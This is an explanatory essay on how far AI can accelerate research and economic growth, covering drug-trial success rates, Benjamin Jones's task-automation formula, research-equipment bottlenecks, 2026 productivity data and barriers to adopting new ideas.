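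AI has improved drugs' chance of success only in Phase I trials. Phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe and how the body processes it, while Phase II tests whether it works against the disease. Roland reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs at small companies pass Phase I, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs, but that the two groups do about equally well in Phase II. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier analysis with a similar pattern, in which 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase I and about 40% passed Phase II. AI therefore seems better at designing molecules that are safe and that the body processes well than at working out what causes a disease. Both samples are small, and companies designed these drugs with older AI.

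Better predictions about disease will probably need more data from people, which come from trials. Slow trials could therefore hold back the discovery of ideas as well as their use.

### The tasks left to people

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, provides a formula for how much AI speeds up progress when it does only some of the work. He treats research and development as a set of weak-link tasks, each done by a person or a machine. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between people and machines to make the fastest progress it can. With the elasticity of substitution between tasks written as ε, as before, progress speeds up by the factor:

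[p·u + (1−p)·n / m^(1−ε)]^(−1/(1−ε))

Here p is people's initial share of research spending, and u is the fraction of their tasks that they still do after AI improves. Machines become m times as productive and do n times as many tasks as before.

Suppose people initially do half the tasks and receive two thirds of the spending, and ε is 0.5. AI then takes over half of people's tasks, so u is 0.5 and n is 1.5. Machines also become ten times as productive. The first term in the brackets is 0.33 and the second is 0.16. Their sum is 0.49, and raising it to the power −2 gives a speed-up of about 4.1. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

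| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines become 10 times as productive | Speed-up if machines become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 9 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 56 |
| 90% | 14 | 225 |
| All | 22.5 | No limit |

Progress would be only 2.25 times as fast if machines became infinitely capable at the tasks they already do but took over no new ones, or if they took over every task without getting any better. A very large acceleration requires AI both to improve and to take over new tasks. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do usually matters more than how well it does them.

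The result also depends on what counts as progress. AI can do nearly all the work of finding a protein's shape, but developing a new medicine also requires testing it on patients. Jones points out that DeepMind's AlphaFold radically improved the prediction of protein shapes without speeding up drug design very much. The same AI can therefore have an enormous effect on the stock of ideas and a modest one on technology in use. The difference should be smaller in mathematics or software, where thinking is most of the work.

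The numbers are less certain than the general argument. The ε of 0.5 comes from a study of how members of research teams affect results, and machines may not combine with people in the same way. Jones also assumes that a laboratory can hire more people without raising wages. In the top row of the table, infinitely productive machines cost almost nothing to use, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on people and hire 50% more. If every laboratory tried this at once, there would not be enough researchers. Without the extra people, the speed-up would be 1.5 instead of 2.25.

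Jones's formula gives only the initial speed-up, which fades if discoveries make later progress harder. It also applies to one line of research at a time. When the economy combines products, weak links among them could reduce the gain further.

### Research equipment

Even if AI replaced every researcher, laboratories could still be in short supply. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimate how easily researchers can make up for a lack of research capital, which includes everything from computers to particle accelerators. Using American data from 1968 to 2019 and measuring new ideas by patent applications, they find an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8, so extra researchers only partly make up for scarce equipment.

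In data from Growiec and colleagues, patent applications grew by 3.2% a year and research capital by 3.4%, while the number of researchers grew by 2.1%. They conclude that ideas have not become harder to find as such, but that researchers need more and better equipment to find them, and that the effective supply of equipment has not kept up with that of labour.

The next table shows what happens if AI multiplies research labour while the amount of equipment stays the same. It assumes that equipment initially accounts for a third of research costs.

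| Rise in research labour | Rise in new ideas, elasticity of 0.7 | Rise in new ideas, elasticity of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.5-fold | 4-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 10-fold | 24-fold |
| Unlimited | 13-fold | 81-fold |

A model that counted only researchers, with λ = 1, would predict a thousandfold increase for the second row. Including equipment therefore greatly reduces the predicted effect of a vast AI workforce, though the gains are still very large by historical standards. The limit also depends heavily on the elasticity. At Benjamin Jones's value of 0.5, unlimited research labour would only triple the flow of ideas.

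Growiec and colleagues measure research capital by adding up past R&D investment from the national accounts and writing off 15% a year. But that investment includes researchers' pay as well as equipment. Their result may therefore partly show that current research depends on past research, and AI could do research too. If so, the shortage of physical equipment is less serious than they suggest.

In AI research, the scarce equipment is computer chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the project would move about five times as fast with ten times as much computing power. AI systems that do research also use chips that could be running experiments. Adding more of these systems can slow progress if their ideas are no better than the human staff's, because less computing power is left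 to test ideas.

Equipment can also limit the steps after discovery. If an AI system designs a thousand new battery materials, firms still need furnaces to make samples and factories to produce the materials. Higher profits would encourage firms to build more of both, but construction takes time.

### Discoveries and productivity in 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which its AI had found. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. A strongly polynomial algorithm is efficient, and its number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts (2026), a researcher in the field, calls finding one of these algorithms one of the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!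 And strongly poly LP!*

That same month, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour had risen by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, a rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The comparison cannot yet show that AI's discoveries are failing to reach production.

One reason is that the third quarter ended eight weeks before OpenAI released the algorithm, so the discovery could not have affected the figure even if every firm had adopted it immediately. According to Inference Magazine, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as America's main source of mechanical power until 1920.

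The algorithm might also do little for productivity, even in the long run. Firms already solve very large linear programs quickly with older methods, and a better guarantee for the hardest cases might not make their software faster. The discovery may be worth much more to mathematicians than to firms. If productivity does not rise after a run of mathematical breakthroughs, it may be because the ideas have few uses in production rather than because firms are slow to use them.

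Output per hour is also an imperfect measure of technology. It can rise without any new ideas when workers get more machines, so a boom in data centres could make AI's discoveries look more useful than they are. It also misses many benefits. If rentosertib gave retired patients several more years of life, output per hour would hardly change. Conversable Economist suggests that better health from AI research could matter more for human well-being than faster growth.

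Early investment can hide gains too. Suppose a firm with 100 employees has ten of them spend a year reorganising its work around AI. The firm sells 10% less while everyone works the same hours, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The statistics do not count the better way of working that the ten have created. If the ten then return to their usual jobs and all 100 employees can produce 15% more than before the reorganisation, measured productivity rises by 28% from its reduced level. The first year's statistics would make AI look harmful, and the second year's would exaggerate its benefits.

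Nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, observes that America's long-run growth rate stayed at about 2% through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Perhaps the economy needed each of them just to keep growing at that pace. Growth of 2.1% could likewise mean that AI has had no effect so far, or that it has prevented a slowdown. Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times would be more informative than waiting for the national growth rate to change.

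### Barriers outside research

Even fast trials and plentiful equipment might not be enough. EIG, the Economic Innovation Group, argues that millions of AI researchers might not produce a productivity boom, because the main obstacles to growth lie outside research. It builds on Fort and colleagues' study, which does not identify what has slowed growth at all firms, and suggests candidates from other research:

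- Ideas spread more slowly from the most productive firms to the rest.
- The workforce has grown more slowly since the 1970s, which has reduced the rate at which people start new companies.
- Large established firms use political influence to hold back competitors.

AI could help with some of these problems. A reader commenting on EIG's article points out that one AI system can pass everything it has learned to another in seconds. A small firm can also rent the same AI model as the market leader, although it would not get the leader's private data or methods. AI workers could partly make up for slower growth in the workforce. Political influence is harder to overcome, because a firm that can block a competitor's permit can do so whether a person or an AI designed the competitor's product. EIG's argument is therefore stronger where someone can block an idea's use than where firms only lack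 knowledge or staff.

People who expect much faster growth think AI will eventually do the development and building too. Inference Magazine describes the dominant view at AI laboratories as a sequence in which AI systems take over AI research, become far better at research than people, and then work out how to build robots that can do physical work. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has imagined robots building a house from materials they mine and refine on the site, with other robots making the robots. This scenario is the bottom row of Benjamin Jones's table, where people have no tasks left and the speed-up has no limit. Discovery and conversion would then accelerate together, and a single variable could describe both.

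AI could speed these steps, but robots cannot end a shortage of builders until there are enough robots, and people will have to build the first robot factories. Inference Magazine expects the pace of real-world experiments to be the main limit on automated research in robotics, chips and medicine. It predicts that AI will add 3% to 9% a year to economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. The prediction predates the advances of 2026, which have been fastest in fields such as mathematics that need few experiments.

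Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Rentosertib's final trial and approval will take about four years. At that pace, only two such trials fit back to back in ten years, so researchers could use the results of one to design a better drug only once. AI could help researchers test many more drugs at once, but fitting a century of medical progress into a decade would also require much shorter trials, or ways of learning from patients long before a trial ends.
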